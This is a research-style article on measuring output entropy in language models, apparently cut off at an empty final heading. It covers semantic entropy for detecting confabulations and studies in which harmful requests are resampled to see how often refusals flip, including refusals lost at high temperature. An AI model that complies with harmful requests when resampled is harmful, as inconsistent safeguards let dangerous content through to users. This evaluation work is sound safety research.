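# Output entropy as a signal of uncertain or unstable values in language models

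## What output entropy measures and what an underdetermined value is

Output entropy measures how spread out a language model's possible outputs are for one prompt. Most research on it concerns questions with right answers, where a wide spread can be a sign that the model is likely to be wrong. It can also be measured for decisions about values, such as whether to help with a sensitive request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put harmful requests to small open-weight models 20 times each, under different random seeds and temperature settings. One request, for a copyrighted passage, drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently to such requests because it is unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

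If that is right, a developer could use the spread of a model's decisions to find where training and written rules left its values unsettled. But a 10–7–3 split could also come from causes that have little to do with values, such as missing information about the user or noise.

### From token probabilities to a decision

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature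 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a high one spreads it more evenly.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its answer opens with "Sorry" and complies whenever it opens with "Sure", and that at temperature 1 the odds are four to one for "Sorry". Halving the temperature squares the odds to sixteen to one, which raises the refusal rate from 80% to 94%. At temperature 0 the model refuses every time, even though its weights haven't changed. A reported split between refusals and compliance therefore means little without the temperature. Larsen's 20 samples mix four temperatures, from 0 to 1.

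A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers most requests and refuses some, meaning that it declines the request or redirects the user on safety grounds. The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three steps. Annotators choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward high-scoring responses while penalising drift from the original model.

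Some developers also write a specification, a document of rules and principles that they train the model to follow. Anthropic's is a constitution, which plays a crucial role in training according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a target for behaviour that its models do not yet fully meet.

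### Token, semantic and decision entropy

Shannon entropy puts a number on spread. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit bits. For a choice between refusing and complying, a refusal probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit, the maximum. A probability of 0.8 gives 0.72 bits, 0.95 gives 0.29, and certainty gives 0. The curve is nearly flat in the middle, so a 60–40 split still scores 0.97. It is also symmetric: a model that refuses 95% of the time and one that complies 95% of the time have the same entropy.

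Sorted into three categories, the responses to Larsen's copyright request have an entropy of 1.44 bits out of a possible 1.58. Counting the partial answers as compliance lowers it to 1 bit, and counting them as refusals lowers it to 0.61. The choice of categories can therefore change the entropy a good deal without any change in the model's values. Sample size also matters. A model that refuses 95% of the time has about a 77% chance of refusing five times in a row, and an evaluator who stopped there would record an entropy of zero.

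The formula needs a list of outcomes, and different lists give different measures:

- **Token entropy** is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, at one position or averaged over a response.
- **Semantic entropy** groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and takes the entropy over the groups.
- **Decision entropy** takes the entropy over decisions, such as refuse or comply, estimated from repeated samples.

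A model might always refuse a request but word the refusal in ten equally likely ways, each opening with a different token. Token entropy at the first position is then 3.32 bits. If all ten refusals mean the same thing, semantic and decision entropy are both zero. If the stated reason is copyright in half of them and not knowing the text in the other half, semantic entropy rises to 1 bit, while decision entropy stays at zero because every response is still a refusal.

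Average token entropy can also be low when decision entropy is high. Suppose the model that opens with "Sorry" or "Sure" is equally likely to choose either, and every later token follows almost automatically. Over a 100-token response, average token entropy is about 0.01 bits, which suggests near-certainty, but decision entropy is a full bit. Decision entropy is the most direct of the three measures of whether a model's values are unsettled, although it discards the reasons the model gives.

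All three describe outputs, which can look more settled than the computation that produced them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a very small model answered a mathematics question. The sampled answers agreed on one wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but the model's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

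### Variation within a model and disagreement between models

Suppose five models receive the same request and each refuses 60% of the time. Their pooled answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits. If three of the models instead always refused and two always complied, the pool would still contain 60% refusals and have the same entropy, even though no single model's answers varied.

A standard identity separates the two cases:

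$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + I$$

Here $p_k$ is the distribution of decisions from source $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$ over all $K$ sources. $I$ is the mutual information between decision and source, which is how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the decision.

| Five models | Pooled entropy | Average entropy within a model | Mutual information |
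|---|---|---|---|
| Each refuses 60% of the time | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| Three always refuse, two always comply | 0.97 bits | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |

In *CoE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a measure for groups of models from these two parts. They take the first pattern to mean that "multiple reasonable answers exist" and the second to mean that the models are confident but disagree. They tested the measure only on factual questions, so it is a hypothesis that the first pattern means the same thing for questions about values.

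*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives two cautions that also apply here. Models with similar training data can share a blind spot, in which case their agreement understates the uncertainty. Models may also disagree without any of them being uncertain when a question has several correct answers. Value questions may normally have several defensible answers.

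The identity holds whether the sources are models, paraphrases of a prompt, temperatures, or different facts about the user. The meaning of the mutual information depends on what the experimenter varied.

Much of the literature calls the average entropy *aleatoric* uncertainty and the mutual information *epistemic* uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, trace the words to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be inherent in the subject and to remain however much data is added, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could remove. The distinction has practical appeal because the two kinds can call for different responses. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an ambiguous request is a reason to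 ask the user for clarification, while a missing fact is a reason to look something up or defer.

Researchers do not agree on what the labels mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give a simple example in *Position*: a learner has concluded that the probability of some event is either 0 or 1, but cannot tell which. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses call this the maximum, and with equal weight on each hypothesis the mutual information is 1 bit. Those who count the remaining hypotheses call it almost the minimum, since only two are left. A learner who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible seems more ignorant, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

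In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) had already questioned whether the two quantities suit the two concepts. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) add that the average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off.

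Uncertainty is harder to label as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) in conversation, because a chatbot can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise earlier work for calling such ambiguity aleatoric while proposing to reduce it through clarification. A gap in a specification is also hard to label. It looks aleatoric because more examples of the existing rules will not close it, but the developer can close it by writing another rule. Describing uncertainty as variation within a model or disagreement between models requires fewer assumptions.

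### Why a decision might split

At least five causes could produce the split on the copyrighted passage, and several may act at once.

A specification can leave a question open. For example, a rule to respect copyright and a rule to be helpful pull in opposite directions, and neither sets a limit on how many lines of copyrighted text a model may quote. Buyl and colleagues classify such situations by which of two responses each principle favours. In *consensus*, the only case in which the principles settle the choice, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In *conflict*, at least two principles favour different responses. In *indifference*, no principle favours either. They used 21 principles, had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response each one favoured, and found conflict in 15–20% of the response pairs in two datasets of human preferences.

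Developers acknowledge gaps in their rules. Askell and colleagues expect the constitution to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in certain cases, and OpenAI reports finding ambiguities where reasonable readings lead to different behaviour. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that these gaps show up in the distribution of a model's responses, which can include refusals, questions, tentative answers and offers of something narrower. This conceptual argument gives a reason to look at output distributions, but it doesn't establish how much of their spread comes from gaps in the rules.

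**Conflicting training signals.** The rules may be clear while the training data contradict them. Buyl and colleagues found that when the principles agreed on the better response, human annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. These figures probably overstate the annotators' inconsistency, because the researchers took the 21 principles from elsewhere and the annotators never worked from them. Still, a model trained on such labels is pushed in opposite directions on similar cases. A developer would fix this by cleaning the data, since a new rule would do little.

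**Doubt about facts or about the user's intent.** The passage may be out of copyright, or the user may own the rights. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose measuring this kind of doubt as the drop in entropy once the prompt includes a clarification. Suppose a model refuses half the time, which gives 1 bit of decision entropy. It complies 95% of the time when told that the user owns the rights, and refuses 95% of the time when told that the user does not. If the two cases are equally likely, 0.29 bits remain on average, so missing information accounted for the other 0.71 bits and the model's policy on copyright was fairly settled.

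**Near-indifference.** Two responses may be about equally good, such as a refusal that offers a summary and a summary that declines to quote. Training then does little to favor one over the other. At the theoretical optimum of RLHF, the odds between two responses equal the original model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. When the gap is zero, training leaves the original odds unchanged. A judge model (a language model that labels another model's responses) may still label one response "refuse" and the other "partial".

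Some of the measured variation is noise. Sampling occasionally produces a response that the model gives only 2% of the time, and rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can change the output even under greedy decoding. The judge model can also give identical responses different labels, which makes it look as if the model being tested changed its decision. Larsen found this on 9 of the 154 prompts for which one model had produced five identical responses.

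### Underdetermined and unstable values

An *underdetermined value* is a value question that the specification and training do not settle. An *unstable value* is a value judgement that changes with something that should not matter, such as the random draw, a paraphrase, irrelevant context or a user who merely insists. A *flip* is a change of decision between samples of the same prompt, and it is one form of instability when the decision depends on a value. Underdetermination is one possible cause of this instability.

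A value can be unstable without being underdetermined. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that paraphrasing a prompt can change a model's output even when the weights and decoding method stay fixed. If a model refuses a plainly forbidden request in one wording and grants it in another, the rule was clear and the model failed to apply it consistently. Calling this instability requires a view about which differences between prompts should affect the decision. For example, a model behaves well if it refuses to reproduce a copyrighted passage but agrees once the user produces a licence, because the licence changes the case.

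Conversely, a model can be confident where its specification gives no answer, because training can settle questions that nobody has answered in writing. Preference data usually record one response as better, whether or not the principles favour it. Razeghi observes that when the principles don't decide between responses, the choice depends on instructions to annotators, tie-breaking rules or the way the developer aggregates votes.

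Under the RLHF formula, a weaker drift penalty can greatly reduce output entropy even when the specification and the annotators' preferences stay the same. Suppose the rules don't cover a request, 60% of annotators prefer a refusal, and the original model was evenly split between refusing and complying. A reward model that fits those annotators scores refusal higher than compliance by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a drift penalty of weight 1, the trained model refuses 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of refusal become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and it refuses 98% of the time.

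Low decision entropy in one model is therefore weak evidence that its rules settle a question. If five developers each filled the same gap in their rules differently, they could produce the five decided models from the earlier example, which have 0.97 bits of disagreement between them even though each has zero entropy. Five developers with clear but different rules could produce the same numbers.

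## Semantic entropy in tests with right answers

Output entropy is easiest to test as a sign of uncertainty on questions with right answers, because researchers can check whether a model makes more mistakes when its answers vary. Much of this work uses semantic entropy, which detects factual errors fairly well. But it misses errors that a model repeats consistently, and it can be high just because a question has several valid answers. Both problems also matter when entropy is used to study values.

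### From sampled answers to a score

To measure semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those that share a meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Answer | Times sampled | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
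| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

If every wording counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is 2.45 bits. The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either one is true, the other must be too. A language model checks for this two-way entailment and is given the question along with the answers, because an answer like "Canberra" doesn't state anything on its own. To save time, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

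Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They grouped answers with a small model trained to recognise entailment, whose judgements matched their own hand labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Their version weights each answer by the probability the language model assigns to it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version that counts answers instead, as in the table. It performed about as well, and it works for models whose developers do not reveal probabilities.

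### How well it detects wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open-weight models, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions that the model must answer from memory, while CoQA questions come with a passage that contains the answer. In ten sampled answers per question, the largest model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right.

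The usual measure of how well entropy detects wrong answers is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings scored 0.79 and 0.66, so on TriviaQA most of the signal came from how many different answers the model gave.

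Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets covering trivia, biomedicine, Wikipedia, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 to compute entropy, plus one at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best answer. They then used GPT-4 to compare that answer with a reference answer.

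| Method | Average AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC was also consistent, between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But an AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, semantic entropy ranks the two in the wrong order. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't provide an entropy threshold above which a user should distrust an answer, or convert 1.30 bits into a probability of error.

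Farquhar and colleagues want to detect one kind of error, *confabulations*, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Their tests counted all errors, including consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

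A confabulation is the factual counterpart of an unstable value, since both change with something that should not matter. But the factual tests also show that arbitrary answers are often wrong, and this finding has no direct equivalent when a decision has no right answer.

### Cheaper and more accurate estimates

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this extra compute by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as its input. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict that label from the hidden state of a single response, without any information about which answers were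 correct.

The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the model began to answer. When the researchers gave a small Llama model passages that contained the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell by almost three quarters. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

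On unfamiliar tasks, these probes detected wrong short answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 8 to 11 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. Full sampling was still more accurate. Probes also require access to the model's internals, and they can learn shortcuts. One probe scored very highly on a biomedical dataset with many yes–no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. Kossen and colleagues suspect it had mainly learned to recognise such questions. A probe for decision entropy could similarly learn to recognise sensitive topics instead of entropy.

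The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) still samples answers but needs fewer of them. It starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrows it using the sampled answers and their probabilities. If a model gives the exact answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, all the ways of saying Canberra must together have at least that probability, so this one sample makes high entropy unlikely. The method keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the method from Farquhar and colleagues to detect hallucinations equally well. However, it requires the answer probabilities and a prior estimate of how many meanings a question's answers might have, which the researchers took from separate training questions.

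A choice between refusing and complying has only two outcomes, so the simplest form of this method applies. If a model refuses ten times out of ten, counting gives a decision entropy of zero. The Bayesian formula gives an expected entropy of 0.36 bits if the evaluator starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely, because ten refusals do not rule out occasional compliance.

Counting also understates entropy when there are many possible meanings, because rare ones may not appear in the sample. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this by comparing small samples with estimates from 100 answers. Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from the number they have seen only once. In the Australian example, where Melbourne appeared once in ten answers,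 a standard ecological correction raises the entropy from 1.30 to 1.53 bits. McCabe and colleagues found that estimating the total number of meanings this way detected wrong answers at least as well as most of the more complex methods they tried. The correction would matter more for open-ended moral advice than for a choice between refusing and complying.

### Confident repeated errors

Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that a model makes in every sample. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two questions that a model answers five times each. The first is on a topic that the model's training covered well, and all five answers are correct. The second is on a topic with little training data, and the model gives the same wrong answer five times. Semantic entropy is zero for both questions.

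In some datasets, the sampled answers were wrong on nearly half of the questions where they all agreed. Semantic entropy gives every question with full agreement the same score, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5.

Ma and colleagues propose using the model's raw scores instead, before the software converts them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so raw scores of 2 and 0 produce the same probabilities, and the same entropy, as scores of 12 and 10. The researchers argue that larger scores indicate more adequate training on similar material. Their measure, semantic energy, performed better than chance but still weakly on the questions with unanimous answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 in tests of two models on two datasets.

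Hidden states may also help. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers to trivia questions were correct. For one model with 7 billion parameters, a classifier that used only sampled meanings scored 0.871, and adding token probabilities and hidden states raised this to 0.908. The hidden states helped most with confident errors. For the other two models, adding both raised the score by less than 0.02.

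Errors can also become consistent partway through a single response. Once a model writes a false claim, it generates the rest of the response from text that includes that claim. If a model writing a biography invents a university for its subject, it may then invent a degree and a supervisor to match.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested semantic entropy on such snowballing errors in long factual answers from four Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one. In the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the 10,900 false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the 2,858 that began a run. The signal was therefore weaker on the larger group of errors, but because the comparison includes only false claims,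 it doesn't give the share that a detector would miss.

The same effect could distort a measurement of a model's values. A response that opens with a refusal will usually go on to justify it. If an evaluator resampled only the later sentences, the decision would look settled even if the model had been equally likely to comply at the start. Each sample should therefore start from the original prompt.

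Starting afresh doesn't solve the larger problem of consistent error. Training can make a model refuse almost every time, even in cases the rules don't cover. An evaluator who uses high entropy to find unsettled values will miss every gap in the rules that training has filled this way.

### Valid diversity scored as uncertainty

Semantic entropy can also be high when a model's answers are compatible and differ only in precision. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the software put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

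*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts semantic entropy by also using entailment that runs in only one direction. Suppose five answers to a question about a date are "in 1926", three are "in the 1920s" and two are "in the early 20th century". Semantic entropy is 1.49 bits, even though all ten answers can be true together. The method transfers the weight of the general answers to the specific answer that entails them, which reduces the entropy to zero. If the answers were 1920, 1926 and 1929, no weight could be transferred, and the method would double the entropy because every pair of answers is contradictory. On questions whose answers had this kind of logical structure, the method improved AUROC over semantic entropy by up to 7.1%.

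Valid answers can be compatible even when none entails another. For example, a model asked to name a French river might say the Loire, the Seine or the Rhône. Dong and colleagues' formulas don't penalize these answers as contradictions but still count them as spread. One dataset that McCabe and colleagues assembled includes questions of this kind with up to 722 acceptable meanings.

Longer texts cause a related problem. When Farquhar and colleagues resampled a sentence in a biography written by GPT-4, the new sentence could be about the person's family one time and their profession the next. The model was varying the order of its facts, which didn't show whether it was unsure of them. The researchers had to split each biography into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. This procedure detected the 45 false claims among the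 150 they extracted better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

In the biography experiment, GPT-4 often replied that the information was unavailable or unknown. When more than half of the answers contained such phrases, the researchers recorded maximum uncertainty. This rule makes sense for factual questions, but in a study of values, refusing is one of the decisions being studied. Under a similar rule for refusals, a model that refused ten times out of ten would receive the highest possible uncertainty score, although its decision entropy is zero.

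Advice about values is likely to vary a lot in valid ways. Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who has padded an expense claim. A model might suggest talking to the colleague in one answer, suggest asking a manager how the company handles such cases in another, and ask how much money is involved in a third. These answers could be compatible steps towards the same judgement or reflect different views about how serious the offence is. Grouping by literal meaning would separate them in either case. Grouping by verdict is better suited to detecting unsettled values, but someone must first decide which differences amount to a different verdict. Similar answers don't reliably indicate settled values either, since preference training can reduce the diversity of a model's answers.

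### A yardstick for value questions

To study values, an evaluator can sample decisions, group them and compute their entropy just as for facts. The evidence that entropy detects errors is harder to apply to values, because every AUROC above depends on an answer key. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly because its correct answers are relatively easy to establish. Liang and colleagues point out that uncertainty "has no ground truth", so researchers evaluate a measure of it against some other property, usually correctness. There is no answer key for whether a model should refuse the copyrighted passage from Larsen's study, quote part of it or quote it in full.

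Settings are also hard to choose without an answer key. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the best detection, because a higher one made answers less accurate and a lower one made them less varied. They could only find this by checking the answers. To choose a temperature in a similar way, an evaluator of value-laden decisions needs a standard other than correctness. Written rules, human judgements and later behaviour could each serve as that standard, but they would test different claims.

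Reviewers could read a developer's specification and label each request as settled or open, without seeing the model's responses. If decision entropy were reliably higher on the open requests, developers could use it to find gaps in their rules. Liang and colleagues describe a similar test for *underspecification*, in which the label describes the question instead of the answer, for example by marking it as ambiguous. For the settled requests, the specification supplies a right answer, so researchers could repeat the factual tests and check whether split decisions predict violations. The labels would be useful only if reviewers broadly agreed on what the rules require, so their disagreement is also worth measuring.

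Researchers could put the same cases to many people and compare how evenly the people and the model divide. A close match would show that the model's entropy follows how contested a question is. It would not show that the model's values are unsettled, because people with firm but opposing views can also split evenly, and a model may reproduce the split among the annotators who supplied its training data. Researchers must also compare which decisions the people and the model make, since a model that usually refuses can have the same entropy as a group of people who would usually help.

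An evaluator can also test whether entropy predicts later behaviour. The evaluator measures entropy on the original prompt, then rewords the prompt, adds irrelevant context or has the user insist, and records whether the decision changes. The evaluator doesn't have to judge which decision is right, only which changes should not affect it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a similar extension for facts, which uses rephrased questions as a form of cross-examination. If high-entropy decisions changed more often, entropy would be a useful warning of unstable values.

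Random sampling alone would produce part of that result. A model that refuses half the time will make different decisions in two independent samples 50% of the time, even if the new wording has no effect. For a model that refuses 95% of the time, the figure is 9.5%. A fair test has to compare refusal rates across many samples of each wording, or subtract the changes expected from resampling alone.

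Later behaviour can show that a value is unstable but not why, because a missing rule and a poorly learned one can produce the same changes. Combining this behaviour with the labels from written rules would help to distinguish the two causes. Instability on requests that the specification clearly settles would suggest that training failed, while instability concentrated on requests it leaves open would suggest that the specification needs another rule.

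## How often refusals flip when the same request is repeated

A small language model given the same harmful request 20 times usually refuses every time. On about a quarter of requests, at least one response is labelled differently from the rest, and on about one in ten the split is substantial. In a study of four such models, copyright requests split far more often than requests about self-harm. Unsettled values would produce this pattern, but labelling errors, gaps in a model's memory and the choice of requests could each account for part of it.

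### Twenty responses to each request

Larsen tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, with no wording added to get around refusals. Each model received every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with five random seeds at each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

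Larsen's main measure, the Safety Stability Index (SSI), is the share of a request's 20 responses that have the most common label. If $n_c$ responses have label $c$, then

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{20}$$

Twenty identical labels give an index of 1, and the copyright request with the 10–7–3 split has an index of 0.5. Larsen calls a request unstable when its index is below 0.8, so at least five of its 20 labels differ from the most common one. The flip rate is a looser measure because it counts every request whose labels are not all the same. A request with 19 refusals and one partial answer counts as a flip, although its decision entropy is only 0.29 bits.

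The index usually falls as decision entropy rises, but it doesn't measure how responses outside the most common label are divided. When the index is 0.5, entropy is 1 bit if the other ten responses all have the same label and 1.5 bits if they split evenly between the two remaining labels.

| Model | Average index | Requests with a flip | Unstable requests | Refusals among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
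| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Qwen 3 refused most often but had the highest flip rate, while Gemma 3 refused least often and was the most consistent. A model's overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how consistent its decisions are. In all four models, most requests produced no flips, and a minority produced most of the variation. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found a similar concentration in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The median entropy was zero across slight variations of a refused request, and instability depended on the type of request.

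### Temperature and partial answers

Some of these flips come from pooling four temperatures. When Larsen compared the five seeds at each temperature separately, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 changed most, from 5.1% to 23.6%, and Qwen 3 changed least, from 12.0% to 18.4%. The average index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, so a higher temperature mostly added occasional exceptions to decisions that stayed the same overall. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, perhaps because some responses had become too incoherent to be useful.

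Many refusals persist at even higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters had refused under greedy decoding, and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests got at least one coherent response that did not refuse. If every request had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% of requests would lose it at least once. Some of the gap arises because the 8.1% includes incoherent responses. The rest suggests that the changes were concentrated in a minority of requests, as in Larsen's study.

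The treatment of partial answers matters about as much as temperature. Larsen recalculated the results with only two labels:

| Scoring | Requests with a flip | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Partial answers count as compliance | 17.8% | 5.3% |
| Partial answers count as refusals | 11.4% | 4.8% |

In the last row, a flip requires at least one response that complied in full and at least one that did not. Fewer than half of the original flips qualify. The others were changes between refusing and giving a hedged or limited answer. These may matter less for safety, but they can still reveal an unsettled value, because a model whose values don't settle how much to say about a topic will vary between those two responses.

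Scoring responses only as refusals or compliance can hide this kind of variation in newer models too. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on biological research requests. Nine of them gave partial answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, a pattern that a simple refusal rate does not show.

### Copyright and self-harm

The result that bears most directly on unsettled values is Larsen's comparison of topics. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories, of which these four show the range:

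| Category | Requests | Average index | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Larsen attributes the steady refusals on self-harm to clear guidance in safety training, and contrasts this with copying text, where the harm is unclear. This explanation fits the numbers, but Larsen did not check it against the developers' rules or training data.

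The category results also need some caution. Larsen assigned the categories after the experiment by searching the requests for keywords, and 292 requests matched none of them. Larsen doesn't identify the model or judge behind the category results, which are also inconsistent with the study's totals. They imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, misinformation and hacking alone, but no model had more than 125 in the full set of 876. The gap between copyright and self-harm is probably too wide for this discrepancy to explain, though the self-harm average is based on only 15 requests.

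Partial answers make the copyright decisions look more divided than they may be. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Its decision entropy is 1.34 bits with three labels, but only 0.47 bits when partial and full answers are combined. The model fairly consistently helped but was inconsistent about how much to supply. A specification would address that inconsistency if it set how many lines a model may quote, not only whether quoting is allowed.

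Decisions may also flip because the model can't recall the text. When asked for a page of a novel, a small model might reply in one sample that it doesn't know the passage, offer a summary in another and invent a page in a third. The judge's instructions did not ask it to check quotations for accuracy, so an invented page could count as compliance and a reply of "I don't know" as a refusal, even if copyright played no part in either. Researchers could test this by also requesting equally famous passages that are out of copyright. If the decisions split just as much on those, the cause is more likely to be memory than values.

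Another possibility is that the models respond more consistently to requests that contain alarming words. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" had a slightly higher index, though the correlation was weak (0.18). In the same analysis, surface features such as word length and the number of alarming words predicted which requests would be unstable with an AUROC of 0.73. A request for song lyrics contains few alarming words, so a model that had learned to refuse requests based on their vocabulary would be inconsistent on copyright and consistent on bombs. Its consistent refusals would be little evidence that it had a settled view of the harm involved.

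The comparison is also limited because AdvBench and HarmBench contain requests that a model is supposed to refuse, so copyright may be one of the few topics in them with a strong case for helping. Split responses on one contested topic are weak evidence for a general rule. A better test would cover many contested and many clear topics, labelled in advance using the specification.

As further evidence that models waver on borderline requests, Larsen reports that requests with higher compliance rates had a lower index within each model, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Much of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. With two labels, the index of a request that a model usually refuses equals 1 minus its compliance rate, so three compliant responses out of 20 give 0.85 and six give 0.70. The index rises with compliance only when a model complies more than half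 the time, and few requests can be in that range when at least 78% of all responses are refusals. The correlation would therefore appear even if the requests with some compliance were not borderline in any other sense.

### Noise from judges and hardware

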